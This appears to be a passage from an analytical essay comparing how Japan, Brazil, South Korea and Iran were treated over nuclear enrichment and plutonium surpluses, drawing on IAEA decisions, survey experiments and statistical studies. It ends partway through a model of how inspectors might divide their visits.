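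Iran's complaint about its attackers is harder to answer. Israel never joined the NPT, and most observers assume it has nuclear weapons. The United States is one of the treaty's depositaries, the governments that formally administer it, yet it bombed facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. Najafi asked why countries that say they care about the treaty hadn't condemned this. A breach of safeguards is grounds for referring a country to the Security Council, but no article of the NPT authorises bombing its facilities in response.

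### Did distrust help produce what it feared?

The order of events from 2018 on gives some support to this idea. The United States reimposed sanctions while Iran was keeping the deal, and Iran then exceeded the deal's limits. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent days after sabotage at Natanz, and it cut off nearly all inspection after it was bombed. Governments that had always suspected Iran could cite each of these steps as proof that it wanted weapons, which is the self-confirming pattern that Wendt's argument about security dilemmas predicts.

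Iran had choices at every stage, though. It could have answered sabotage by complaining to the Security Council, or by adding centrifuges to make uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent. Instead it chose the step that brought it closest to a weapon, which it could take within days because it already had the machines and a stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent.

The early history fits the theory less well. Iran hid its uranium and worked on warheads before Natanz became public and before most of the sanctions. It already had enemies by then, and had fought an eight-year war against Iraq, which used chemical weapons. But fear of Iraq is a reason to want a bomb, so it doesn't count against weapons intent.

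Outside pressure also seems to have worked at least once. The 2007 intelligence estimate attributed the 2003 halt mainly to international scrutiny after the exposure of Iran's undeclared work. In 2015 Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium after years of sanctions. In both cases Iran had reason to expect something for its restraint. After May 2018 it kept to the limits for a year but got very little in return, so it had much less reason to continue.

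The wars may have made Iran more likely to want a weapon, as others had long suspected it did. Levite and Dalton think some states, including Iran, might now conclude that being able to build a weapon isn't enough and that they need the weapon itself. Khamenei, who by the American account had withheld permission to build one since 2003, is dead. If his successors decide to build a bomb after two wars, that decision would be poor evidence of what Iran intended before the wars.

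## Which counts most: alliance, past conduct or openness?

The four countries have different kinds of surplus, so even an impartial government would have treated them somewhat differently. Japan has a stockpile, and Brazil has a plant with no spare capacity. Iran had a stockpile and working plants in June 2025. South Korea has only plans. It holds no plutonium stock and produces no fissile material, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Republic of Korea*.

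| | Japan | Brazil | South Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material or plant | 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, 9.9 of them in Japan | Plant enriching to about 5 per cent | None yet; wants enrichment and pyroprocessing | 440.9 kg of uranium at 60 per cent in June 2025, and three working plants |
| Amount against need | 63 years' supply at the planned rate of use | 25–30 per cent of what two reactors need | Buys all its enriched uranium abroad | Almost no civilian use for the 60 per cent uranium |
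| Alliance with the US | Defence treaty and nuclear guarantee | Rio Treaty, no nuclear guarantee | Defence treaty and nuclear guarantee | None; a partner under the Shah |
| Past violations | None comparable; secretly studied a bomb in 1968–70 | Secret programme, before it accepted full safeguards | Sought a bomb in the 1970s; undeclared experiments until 2000 | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium work; weapons research |
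| Inspection terms | Additional Protocol | IAEA and Argentine inspectors, no Additional Protocol | Additional Protocol since 2004 | Additional Protocol applied 2003–06 and 2016–21; no access to bombed sites |
| Outcome | Long-term US consent since 1988 | Plant accepted in 2004 after a compromise | No US consent; talks continue | Sanctions, a deal, more sanctions, bombing |

### How much do the technical facts explain?

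The amount of material explains almost none of the difference in how states are treated, since Japan has by far the most and kept its permission, while South Korea had none and was refused.

Speed doesn't distinguish Japan from Iran very well either, since each could probably have produced metal for a weapon within a few weeks if it had working conversion plants.

Civilian need is a better guide. By that measure, an impartial observer would have worried more about Iran than about Brazil from 2021, when Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Japan is harder to judge because its plutonium is in a form that reactors can burn, but Japan has far more of it than they need.

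But the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme began long before 2021. When the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, the country had produced only small amounts of low-enriched uranium and had no surplus yet. The technical facts probably explain much of the alarm about Iran between 2021 and 2025, but they don't explain how the dispute started or why South Korea was refused.

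### Two allies with different permissions

Japan and South Korea both host American troops and have an American promise of nuclear protection. Washington has let Japan reprocess spent fuel since 1977 and has never let South Korea do so, so the alliance can't explain the difference. Openness can't explain it today, because both countries apply the Additional Protocol. In its report for 2007, the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion" for South Korea, meaning that it found all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use (Goldschmidt 2009, *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*).

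Past conduct fits better, since South Korea's government tried to get a bomb in the 1970s, while Japan's only studied the idea. South Korea's later experiments, which it disclosed in 2004, can't have caused a refusal that began about thirty years earlier. They may have helped prolong it, and Rauf (2026) still raised them this February. But past conduct doesn't explain Washington's change of mind in 2025, which came with a large South Korean investment deal.

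An alliance can also affect whether a country makes nuclear fuel at all. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* examines American attempts to stop countries from enriching and reprocessing, and finds that the most important factor was usually the country's relationship with Washington. Governments were most likely to give up the technology if they thought the relationship was vital and that a fuel plant would endanger it. South Korea did so in 1976.

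Washington can therefore stop many allied plants before construction starts. It agreed to most of the allied surpluses that exist today, so comparing existing surpluses makes it look more lenient towards allies than it has been.

### Two secret programmes, no American guarantee

Brazil and Iran had both run secret enrichment programmes, neither had an American nuclear guarantee, and in 2004 both were arguing with the IAEA. If openness had counted most, Iran might have been judged more favourably than Brazil. It had signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and was acting as if the protocol were in force. The IAEA (2004) reported that Iran had since given inspectors timely access to nuclear sites, although it restricted their photography and hadn't yet let them into Parchin, a military site. Brazil refused to sign the protocol and had put screens around its centrifuges.

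Brazil had a much better recent record, because its secret work had ended long before, while Iran, by the IAEA's account, had stopped misleading inspectors only in October 2003. In an *Introductory Statement* to the board that November, ElBaradei said that "a confidence deficit has been created", and a year of better behaviour was not enough to remove it.

Brazil was also on good terms with Washington, while Iran was an enemy, so comparing the two can't show whether past conduct or the relationship mattered more. Brazil's own history helps a little, since Washington opposed its programme in the 1970s but accepted it in 2004, with the same defence pact in force both times. That suggests conduct mattered, though the end of military rule had also made Brazil an easier partner.

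### South Korea's experiments and Iran's

South Korea and Iran are the clearest comparison, because both did undeclared work on uranium and plutonium while under full safeguards. The IAEA reported on both countries within a week of each other in November 2004.

On 23 August 2004, South Korea disclosed that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a government laboratory, had enriched uranium in early 2000. They vaporised the metal and used lasers to separate the uranium-235. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium and produced 200 mg of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10.2 per cent and a peak of 77 per cent. The product contained about 20 mg of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. That was far too little for a bomb, but the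 scientists had learned that the method worked.

More came out as inspectors looked further. South Korea had made about 154 kg of uranium metal in the 1980s, and some of this work emerged only through the agency's checks. In 1982 scientists in Seoul had also dissolved a small fuel assembly from a research reactor and tried to extract its plutonium. The assembly had contained about 0.7 g, and South Korea thought that less than 40 mg had ended up in the solution. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past* gives 0.7 g as the amount separated, but that was the amount the reactor had produced.)

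Iran had done all of these things too. It turned more uranium into metal than South Korea did, but its lasers reached lower levels of enrichment and its experiments produced less plutonium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) describes 113 experiments that turned uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate compound, into metal. Iran also had a centrifuge programme, which South Korea did not have.

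| | South Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Period of undeclared work | 1979 to 2000, on and off | 1981 to 2003 |
| Uranium metal | About 154 kg produced | 377 kg of uranium tetrafluoride converted to metal |
| Laser enrichment | 200 mg; average 10 per cent, peak 77 | Milligrams; highest average 8 per cent, peak 13 |
| Centrifuges | None reported | 18 years of development, secret tests with uranium, and the Natanz plant |
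| Plutonium | 0.7 g produced, under 40 mg thought to be in solution | About 100 mg |

South Korea's enrichment of uranium to 77 per cent looks bad and should count against it, but a laser experiment can reach a high peak in a few specks of material without being able to produce a useful amount. Iran's lasers performed worse partly because its supplier couldn't get export licences for some of the equipment. IAEA experts thought the complete system Iran had ordered could have made highly enriched uranium, although the contract specified enrichment of only 3.5 to 7 per cent.

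South Korea had hidden its work stubbornly. It refused inspectors access to the laser laboratory twice, in December 2002 and April 2003. It let them in the following March but wouldn't allow samples, and kept insisting that the laser programme used no nuclear material. Inspectors had found traces of plutonium at the Seoul reactor in 1997, but South Korea admitted the experiment behind them only in March 2004. Its old records listed the fuel dissolved in that experiment as still inside the reactor, and later as fuel that had never been in one.

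South Korea's disclosure of the experiments was only partly voluntary. A Western diplomat told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that South Korean officials had probably realised they had to come forward before inspectors found out. The Nautilus Institute's *Hayes Says ROK Cover-Up Demonstrated Importance of Inspections* (2004) quotes an article that credits environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol with forcing the disclosure. South Korea's government said it hadn't known about the experiments, which only the head of the laboratory had authorised. A diplomat who spoke to the Arms Control Association found this hard to believe, given the 14 scientists involved, the expensive equipment and the earlier efforts to deceive the agency.

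Iran's deception went further. It denied testing centrifuges with uranium, and blamed leaking valves for 1.9 kg of missing uranium gas that it had in fact used in the tests. It changed its story in October 2003, after inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at the workshop involved.

South Korea and Iran differed more in how they acted after promising to cooperate. South Korea let inspectors take samples, interview scientists and seal the dismantled equipment, though it said it had no operating records for the plutonium experiment. Iran also opened many sites, but every building at Lavisan-Shian, a former defence research site in Tehran, was demolished after November 2003. Iran said the cause was a property dispute with the city. Whatever the reason, the IAEA could no longer check what had happened there.

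### What the board decided

The IAEA's board did not refer either country to the Security Council at first. On 26 November 2003 it adopted a resolution that "strongly deplores" Iran's breaches but did not refer the case. Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, attributes this mainly to a deal with Britain, France and Germany, under which Iran suspended enrichment and agreed to sign the Additional Protocol.

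Exactly a year later the board dealt with South Korea. It agreed on a statement read by its chair rather than adopting a resolution. The chair called the failure to report "of serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign of the experiments continuing (IAEA, 2004). The board welcomed South Korea's cooperation and never formally found it in non-compliance.

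Iran lost its reprieve in 2005, after it restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. On 24 September the IAEA's board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance (IAEA, 2005). South Korea and Japan voted for the resolution and Brazil abstained. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006.

The breaches the board cited in 2005 were the ones it had read about in November 2003, and they hadn't become worse. But by 2005 Iran had broken a suspension that the board itself described as voluntary and not legally binding, and inspectors still had important questions after two and a half years of work. Iran has some reason to say that the board used old offences to punish it for leaving a negotiation.

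### Politics or real differences?

The journalist Gareth Porter makes the strongest accusation of bias in Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009). He says South Korea had admitted to everything Iran was found to have done, but escaped the same treatment because it was an American ally. He is wrong about the scale, since South Korea had no centrifuge programme. He also calls South Korea's uranium "bomb-grade", which ignores its average enrichment of 10 per cent.

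Porter has a stronger case on the formal decision. Goldschmidt thinks South Korea was clearly in non-compliance and that politics played a dominant role in letting it off. South Korea was then taking part in the six-nation talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and a referral would have embarrassed it. The board also hadn't yet found Iran in non-compliance, so a finding against South Korea would have condemned the lesser offender first.

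Two earlier cases suggest what consistent treatment would have looked like. In 1992 a new Romanian government revealed that its Communist predecessor had secretly separated 100 mg of plutonium. The board reported Romania to the Security Council "for information purposes", according to the Belfer Center's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*. It did the same in March 2004 with Libya, which had admitted to a weapons programme and agreed to give it up. Neither report led to punishment. The board could have used the same procedure for South Korea with little harm, and Goldschmidt still wanted it to do so in 2009.

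The American alliance may not have been what saved South Korea from referral. Porter, citing a *Washington Post* story, writes that some American officials wanted to refer South Korea to set a precedent for use against Iran. They lost interest when the Europeans reached a new agreement with Tehran in November 2004. If that is right, Washington came close to seeking the referral of its own ally. In 2005 the board was just as lenient with Egypt, which had no American defence treaty and no Additional Protocol. But Egypt had close ties to Washington, so its case doesn't rule out favouritism.

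Politics probably explains why South Korea escaped the formal finding of non-compliance it deserved. It explains much less of why Iran remained under investigation, because Iran had a larger programme, a longer pattern of deception and a possible military connection. James Acton's *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009) recommends judging only what a state did, not why. If the board had done that, it would have found both states in non-compliance, but it would still have had more to investigate in Iran.

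### Iran as an American partner

Iran's history allows a comparison of how Washington treated the same country as a partner and later as an adversary. In the 1970s the Shah was an American partner who wanted 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power within about two decades, and the United States hoped to sell him reactors. But documents published by the National Security Archive show that Presidents Ford and Carter both made the risk of proliferation, including the Shah's possible interest in a bomb, central to their negotiating positions.

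Their main concern was plutonium. A large reactor discharges roughly 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which up to 1 per cent is plutonium. For 23 such reactors:

23 × 20,000 kg × 0.01 = 4,600 kg a year

That would have been 575 significant quantities a year if Iran had reprocessed all of it. American officials also doubted that Iran's economy could absorb so many reactors, and the same argument about need came up over Natanz.

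In its nuclear talks with Iran, the United States wanted the right to decide where anyone could reprocess, store or make fuel from plutonium produced with American materials and equipment. The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Working Group* describes this as tougher than past American agreements but softer than the terms for Israel and Egypt, which ruled out domestic reprocessing. Iran got the softer terms because it had joined the NPT and supported IAEA safeguards. Israel was at least as close a partner but hadn't joined the NPT, so in this case accepting the rules counted for more than close partnership. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, also discussed buying back spent fuel with the Shah, according to another release by the National Security Archive.

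Byrne and Burr (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, find that American arguments with the Shah closely resembled the ones that preceded the 2015 nuclear deal. American officials were suspicious of the Shah even though he was a partner, but they responded by haggling over contract terms, whereas later governments used sanctions and bombs against Iran. The partnership seems to have changed how officials responded more than how suspicious they were. Some of the harsher response was due to Iran's later conduct, though, since nobody had caught the Shah's government with a secret enrichment programme.

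### Iran under full inspection

The other test within Iran is January 2016 to May 2018, when Iran kept to the main limits of the nuclear deal and inspectors had more access there than in any other country. If openness were enough to make a nuclear programme acceptable, Iran's should have been acceptable during those years.

Iran's nuclear programme under the 2015 deal was acceptable to President Obama but not to President Trump, who withdrew from the deal. Iran's plants, uranium stock and inspection terms were essentially the same under both presidents, so the American decision depended on who was in office. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China all stayed in, so openness apparently satisfied most of the governments involved.

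Inspections also couldn't show what Iran would do once the limits expired, which was the critics' worry. But openness may have protected Iran from being bombed, since the bombing came only after Iran had cut back inspections and begun enriching to 60 per cent. Both changes happened in the same few months of 2021, so it's impossible to tell which mattered more.

### What four cases can't settle

Past conduct fits these comparisons best. It matches the different treatment of Brazil and Iran, most of the difference between South Korea and Iran, and part of the difference between Japan and South Korea. Alliance is a poor guide to whom Washington trusts with plutonium, because Washington distrusted both South Korea and the Shah, but it is a better guide to how Washington acts on its distrust. Openness had the least effect by itself, since Brazil was treated well without the Additional Protocol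 and Iran was treated badly while applying it. But the IAEA learned much of what it knows about South Korea's and Iran's past conduct through inspections, so the effects of openness and past conduct are hard to separate.

This ranking could easily be wrong, because three yes-or-no factors combine in eight ways and four countries can cover at most four of them. The most useful missing case is a state hostile to the United States that has a clean record, open plants and a surplus like Japan's. If Washington objected to that surplus, the state's hostility would be the obvious reason. An ally with a record as bad as Iran's would be nearly as informative, but South Korea doesn't qualify because its experiments were too small.

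The factors also influence each other. A rival that fears attack has more reason than an ally to hide its activities, and hiding them worsens its record. If hostility helped produce Iran's bad record, some of the suspicion that seems to come from Iran's conduct really comes from its being a rival.

Adding less controversial cases wouldn't help much. Germany and the Netherlands both have large enrichment plants that hardly anyone objects to, but they are American allies with good records and open plants, so any of the three explanations would fit them.

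## Do surveys and statistics show the same pattern?

In a survey experiment, researchers can change one fact about a country and keep everything else the same, which is impossible when comparing the histories of Japan, Brazil, South Korea and Iran. Statistical studies can't isolate a single fact this way, but they can cover more than four countries. Both kinds of evidence suggest that reactions to a nuclear programme depend a lot on which country owns it. But most of the experiments so far have been about countries that are openly building a bomb, and the statistics cover what governments did rather than what they believed.

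### Attacking a country that is building a bomb

In the best-known experiments, Tomz and Weeks (*Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, 2013) told British and American respondents about an unnamed country that was close to developing nuclear weapons. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, whether it was an ally, how much it traded and how strong its armed forces were, then asked whether respondents would support a military strike on it.

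Respondents were much less willing to attack a democracy than an otherwise identical autocracy, mainly, it seems, because they saw the democracy as less threatening and attacking it as less moral. Whether the target was a democracy made little difference to how much they expected their own country to lose in a strike or how likely they thought the strike was to fail.

A survey of 4,002 Americans in September 2023 tested the effect of alliances. It used almost the same story, but the country was always a democracy. The survey varied whether the country had signed a military alliance with the United States and whether it imprisoned or tortured people for their beliefs. The table shows the share of respondents who supported a strike.

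| | Respects human rights | Violates human rights |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance with the US | 38.3 per cent | 46.9 per cent |
| Alliance with the US | 33.8 per cent | 46.4 per cent |

On average the alliance lowered support by about 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance, although the reduction was statistically significant when support was measured on a five-point scale instead of by a yes-or-no answer. Human rights abuses raised support by 10.6 points, and the alliance didn't significantly change that effect. So a country's behavior mattered more than whether it was an ally, as in the four country cases, although torturing dissidents is very different from hiding uranium. A third of these Americans supported bombing even a democratic ally with a good human rights record, which may mean that people answer such questions lightly.

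Respondents in the 2023 survey read that the country would have its first bomb within six months, so they didn't have to judge whether it had a weapons plan. They had to judge whom the bomb would threaten and whether to stop it. This is close to Wendt's comparison of British and North Korean weapons, but very different from the dispute over Japan's plutonium, which is about whether anyone plans a bomb at all.

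### Is it democracy or race?

In *Separate but Unequal* (2025), Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argued instead that Americans who read that a country is a democracy tend to assume it is mostly white, and that this assumption is what makes them reluctant to attack it. They expected the effect to be strongest among people high in ethnocentrism, roughly the belief that one's own culture is superior.

In their reply, Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the data from those experiments. They split the effect of democracy on support for a strike into two parts:

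total effect = α × β + γ

Here α is how much the word "democracy" makes people think a country is white, β is how much that belief changes their support for a strike, and γ is the rest of the word's effect on that support. If α or β is zero, race explains none of the effect.

The evidence for α is thin. In an earlier survey, respondents described the country in their own words, and coders found no mention of skin colour in hundreds of answers. When researchers asked directly, 16 per cent thought a democracy was likely to be mostly white, against 6 per cent for a non-democracy. Some people seem to make the connection when prompted, but most don't.

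Rathbun and his colleagues had tested the role of race themselves by telling some respondents the country's racial make-up. Support for a strike didn't differ significantly between mostly white and mostly nonwhite countries. Describing the country as a democracy lowered support by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when the story left out race, and by 0.25 points when it specified race.

That looks like a reduction of about a fifth, but the experiment was too small to measure it precisely. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.18 for the difference of 0.06, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.41. On this comparison alone, race could account for anything from none to all of the democracy effect. Tomz and Weeks have stronger evidence for the 0.25 that remained, because an effect that large would be unlikely to appear by chance (p = 0.02). In a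 second, larger experiment, the democracy effect shrank when the story described the country as mostly nonwhite, but this narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.07).

Race may contribute to the democracy effect, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. It would also be a poor explanation of the nuclear cases, since Washington has been most generous with Japan.

Democracy fits those cases fairly well, with some exceptions. Japan, South Korea and Brazil are democracies now, and Iran isn't. The United States also opposed Brazil's programme under military rule and accepted it under an elected government. But South Korea had been a democracy for more than two decades when it failed to get American consent in 2015, and Japan was a democracy when the Carter administration tried to stop its reprocessing. American officials who object to a plant in a democracy may be thinking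 about precedent or a later government, which respondents to a survey about an imminent bomb have no reason to consider.

### Arguing about Iran and Australia

*Messaging and the Bomb* (Kwong, 2024) used real agreements instead of invented countries. For the study, YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans in January 2022 about the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and Australia's planned AUKUS submarines, which would run on highly enriched uranium.

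Kwong first asked people to rank five nuclear threats to the United States. Of those asked, 48 per cent put the spread of nuclear weapons to other states last, below the nuclear capabilities of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Kwong takes this as a sign that Americans associate danger with particular countries more than with the weapons. That is plausible, but three of those four countries already had nuclear weapons, and people could reasonably worry more about an existing arsenal than about a possible one.

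Respondents then gave their opinion of each agreement, read one argument for it and one against, and gave their opinion again. Kwong divided them into four groups, each of which read arguments about one subject: the merits of the agreement, its effect on allies, its effect on security, or trust.

Support for the Iran deal fell by 4 to 9 points in all four groups, though supporters still outnumbered opponents. Between 23 and 30 per cent of the original supporters changed their answer, mostly to "don't know", compared with 16 to 20 per cent of the original opponents. The trust group read that inspectors had unprecedented access to Iran's programme and had confirmed that Iran was complying when the United States withdrew. They also read that nobody could trust Iran to keep to the deal. Ten per cent of the original opponents in that group switched to supporting the deal, so evidence about inspections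 may persuade a few opponents.

For the submarines, only the arguments about allies changed support significantly, lowering it by 4 points. The argument against the plan in that group was about France's anger at losing a contract. Support didn't change significantly in the trust group, who read that the submarine fuel would be outside IAEA inspection and that other countries might use the precedent to hide a weapons programme. They also read that Australia had a strong record and wouldn't misuse the fuel.

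The survey can't show that Americans tolerate in an ally what they fear in an adversary, because the Iran deal limited a nuclear programme, while AUKUS would supply one with fuel. Half the respondents hadn't followed AUKUS at all closely, compared with 37 per cent for the Iran deal, and many may not have understood the inspection problem. With about 250 people in each group, the survey could also have missed small changes.

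Public opinion can still matter to governments. Kwong points to the 1994 agreement with North Korea. President Clinton struggled to win public support for it, which made it easier for Republicans in Congress to withhold the money needed to carry it out.

### Which allies should have the bomb?

The Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI), a Washington policy institute, has asked Americans more directly about allies. KEI has an interest in the answers because it is registered in the United States as an agent of a research body that the South Korean government set up. Its September 2025 survey of 1,181 people, also run by YouGov, asked which of nine countries should be able to develop "military nuclear capabilities" (Kim, 2025, *American Public Attitudes on U.S. Foreign Policy in Northeast Asia*).

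| Country | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 24 per cent | 39 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Japan | 24 per cent | 44 per cent | 32 per cent |
| South Korea | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Taiwan | 16 per cent | 50 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Brazil | 9 per cent | 56 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Argentina | 7 per cent | 58 per cent | 35 per cent |
| United Arab Emirates | 7 per cent | 63 per cent | 30 per cent |
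| Saudi Arabia | 6 per cent | 68 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Qatar | 5 per cent | 66 per cent | 29 per cent |

For every country on the list, including the closest allies, more people opposed a nuclear capability than supported one. But the order of support follows American defence commitments quite closely. The three countries with the firmest commitments got the most support, while Brazil and Argentina, which are democracies, got barely more than the Gulf monarchies. Need may also play a part, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all fear a nuclear-armed neighbour and Brazil doesn't have one. Some respondents may have taken "military nuclear capabilities" to include submarines, which would raise support for Australia.

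KEI's *America's Nuclear Red Line* (2025) argues that American opposition to South Korean nuclear weapons doesn't come from distrust. In the same survey, 66 per cent of Americans had a favourable view of South Korea and nearly 63 per cent thought the alliance served American security. If that's right, the public distinguishes, as governments have, between liking a country and wanting it to have a bomb. By contrast, 80 per cent of South Koreans supported having their own nuclear weapons in the Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026).

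"Red line" is too strong, though, and so is Kim's claim that Americans "overwhelmingly oppose" a South Korean arsenal, since 50 per cent opposed it and 30 per cent took neither side. A month earlier, in August, YouGov had questioned 1,500 Americans for KEI's own poll, Kim's *Trilateral Survey* (2025), and KEI (2025) described them as divided on whether South Korea and Japan should develop nuclear weapons. Opinion is unlikely to have moved so far in a few weeks. More likely, many people have no settled view and respond to the wording.

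The list also contains no American adversary. Even if it did, a question about who should have weapons wouldn't reveal whose plutonium people suspect.

### Open plants and secret ones

Statistical studies of governments address ambiguous capacity more directly. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) uses event data, which are systematic records of how governments act towards each other, to study how the United States treats states with enrichment or reprocessing facilities. The United States made more cooperative overtures to states that had laboratory-scale facilities and were open about them. It made fewer to states that made a concerted effort to hide their facilities, whether at the laboratory stage or the larger pilot stage.

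This is the best statistical support for the idea that openness matters, but it doesn't mean the United States approved of the open plants. Mattiacci and colleagues suggest that the overtures may be meant to discourage a state from going further. Washington's reactor talks with the Shah of Iran fit this description.

The finding about secrecy is harder to interpret. The United States can't react to a plant it doesn't know about, so either American intelligence had discovered these plants or something else kept relations poor. Hostility is an obvious candidate, because a state that already has bad relations with the United States gets fewer overtures and has more reason to hide its facilities. Secrecy and fewer overtures would then occur together even if secrecy had no effect of its own.

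### Promises, treaties and former rebels

Other states might also infer a state's intentions from what it does about its nuclear programme. Political scientists call an action a costly signal if a state with different intentions would be less willing to take it. In a draft conference paper, *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) tested three possible signals: publicly promising to build nuclear weapons, ratifying the NPT, and producing a lot of nuclear electricity. He also looked at whether a state's leader had once been a rebel, which a government can't easily change. He reasoned that people see rebels as aggressive risk-takers and so expect them to want nuclear weapons.

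The data cover 31 countries that had an enrichment or reprocessing plant at some point between 1941 and 2000, including Japan, Brazil, South Korea and Iran. Fuhrmann left out any country once it had openly tested a weapon. He paired each remaining country with its neighbours and the major powers for every year from 1945, and recorded whether the other state started a military dispute, from a threat to a war. Suspicion of a nuclear programme should make such disputes more likely.

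In the simple comparison, all four factors looked important. Disputes were about twice as common after a promise to build weapons and about 40 per cent less common for members of the NPT. They were nearly 30 per cent less common for states that produced a lot of nuclear electricity, and three times as common for states led by a former rebel. Once Fuhrmann accounted for military power, distance, trade, past conflict and other differences, none of the three signals (the promise, NPT membership and nuclear electricity output) had a statistically significant effect. Having a former rebel as leader still raised the probability of a dispute by 67 per cent.

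Fuhrmann concludes that governments judge intentions more by who the leader is than by costly signals. His figures don't really support such a firm contrast. Converting his estimates into odds gives these 95 per cent confidence intervals:

- former rebel as leader: from 10 per cent higher odds of a dispute to 170 per cent higher
- promise to build weapons: from 20 per cent lower to 130 per cent higher
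- NPT membership: from 45 per cent lower to 60 per cent higher

The intervals overlap so much that promises could have as large an effect as rebels. NPT membership could be strongly reassuring or not at all.

The effect of rebel leaders also disappears when Fuhrmann looks only at rivals, so it wouldn't help explain how Israel or the United States judges Iran. He also ran a narrower test that counted only cases where a state attacked another's nuclear plants or seriously considered doing so. There were 40 such cases, and his first version of the test excluded 21 of them. The rebel effect became statistically significant only after he changed the test to include some of those 21. He had good reasons for the changes, but the result is fragile because it depends on so few cases.

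Another problem with using this study to judge a surplus is that Fuhrmann measured how much nuclear electricity a country produced, not whether its reactors could use the nuclear material its plants made. By his measure, a country with many reactors should look reassuring even if it has accumulated far more plutonium than they can burn. Natanz aroused suspicion because it had no reactor to supply, which total electricity output reflects only roughly.

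### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

Regime type has the most consistent support. Survey respondents are reluctant to support attacking a democracy's weapons programme, and in Fuhrmann's data democracies were much less likely to start disputes with each other than with other states. That difference was about five and a half times as large as the effect of a rebel leader. The agreement is reassuring because the methods have different weaknesses. People can say anything in a survey, and real disputes often have nothing to do with nuclear plants.

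The results for alliances depend on the question. In one survey, an alliance made little difference to whether Americans would bomb a country about to get its first nuclear weapon. In another, support for letting a country have nuclear weapons followed American defence commitments fairly closely. The results may differ because the first survey described an unnamed country that had "signed a military alliance", while the second named countries people already had views about, such as Japan. Fuhrmann found fewer disputes between states with similar sets of allies, though in his main analysis the evidence fell just short of the usual standard.

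The statistical studies appear to conflict on openness. States with open facilities received more American overtures, but NPT membership, which brings inspections, had no clear effect on disputes. Both findings could be true if openness helps a state attract overtures but doesn't protect it from threats. For example, the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal despite Iran's openness under it.

None of these studies tests whether a state's past nuclear conduct affects how others read its capacity, although that explanation fitted the country cases best. Fuhrmann found that earlier disputes between two states made new ones more likely, but a history of disputes such as border clashes is different from a history of safeguards breaches.

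### An experiment on one surplus

A direct test would describe the same surplus to every respondent. The owner would be a democracy with ten tonnes of separated plutonium, few reactors able to use it, no known weapon design and no record of breaking inspection rules. Researchers would randomly vary only whether the country was an ally or a rival and whether it gave inspectors full or restricted access.

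Respondents should estimate the chance of a secret weapons plan, learn about the plutonium and the inspections, estimate the chance again, and then choose a response, from doing nothing to sanctions or a strike. The first estimates would show how much their priors differ between the ally and the rival. If the same evidence then multiplied the odds by more for the rival than for the ally, that would point to bias. If people who gave both states the same final probability still wanted to punish only the rival, the difference would come from the stakes or from favouritism.

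The dispute about race suggests that the story has to state a rival's type of government and whether it has cheated before, because respondents might otherwise assume that it is a dictatorship or a past cheater. Some people won't believe the story even then. Real names such as Japan and Iran would make it more convincing but would bring back the history that the experiment is meant to remove, so both versions would be worth running.

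If about half of respondents favour sanctions, such a survey would need about 800 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between ally and rival. Testing whether inspections reduce support for sanctions by 10 points more for an ally than for a rival would take about 3,100, because that means comparing two differences. Researchers should also survey officials and intelligence analysts, who know much more about inspections than the public does, and people in China, for whom Japan is the rival.

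## Can friends and rivals be held to one standard?

Governments can treat two nuclear programmes differently and still apply one standard, just as a bank can lend to one customer and refuse another under the same rule. The treatment becomes unfair when governments excuse in an ally what they would punish in a rival with the same plants, record and openness. Some arguments for leniency towards allies would justify even that.

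### The case for unequal treatment

Inspectors can't watch everybody equally closely. Roberts (2012) points out in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* that the number of significant quantities under IAEA safeguards, each about a weapon's worth of material, grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while inspectors worked about the same number of days. Inspection time per significant quantity therefore fell to roughly a fifth of its earlier level. Hundreds of the facilities involved posed very little risk.

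Suppose inspectors have ten visits to divide between two states. One has a 1 per cent chance of cheating and the other a 20 per cent chance, and each visit has a 10 per cent chance of catching a cheat. With these invented figures, the number of cheats they would miss in 1,000 such pairs is:

| Visits to the trusted state | Visits to the suspect state | Cheats missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 124 |
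| 1 | 9 | 86 |
| 0 | 10 | 80 |

Dividing visits equally between the states gives the worst result. Never visiting the trusted state gives the best result, but only if that state behaves the same without visits. If the lack of visits raised its chance of cheating from 1 to 2 per cent, inspectors would miss 90 cheats, and keeping one visit would have been better.

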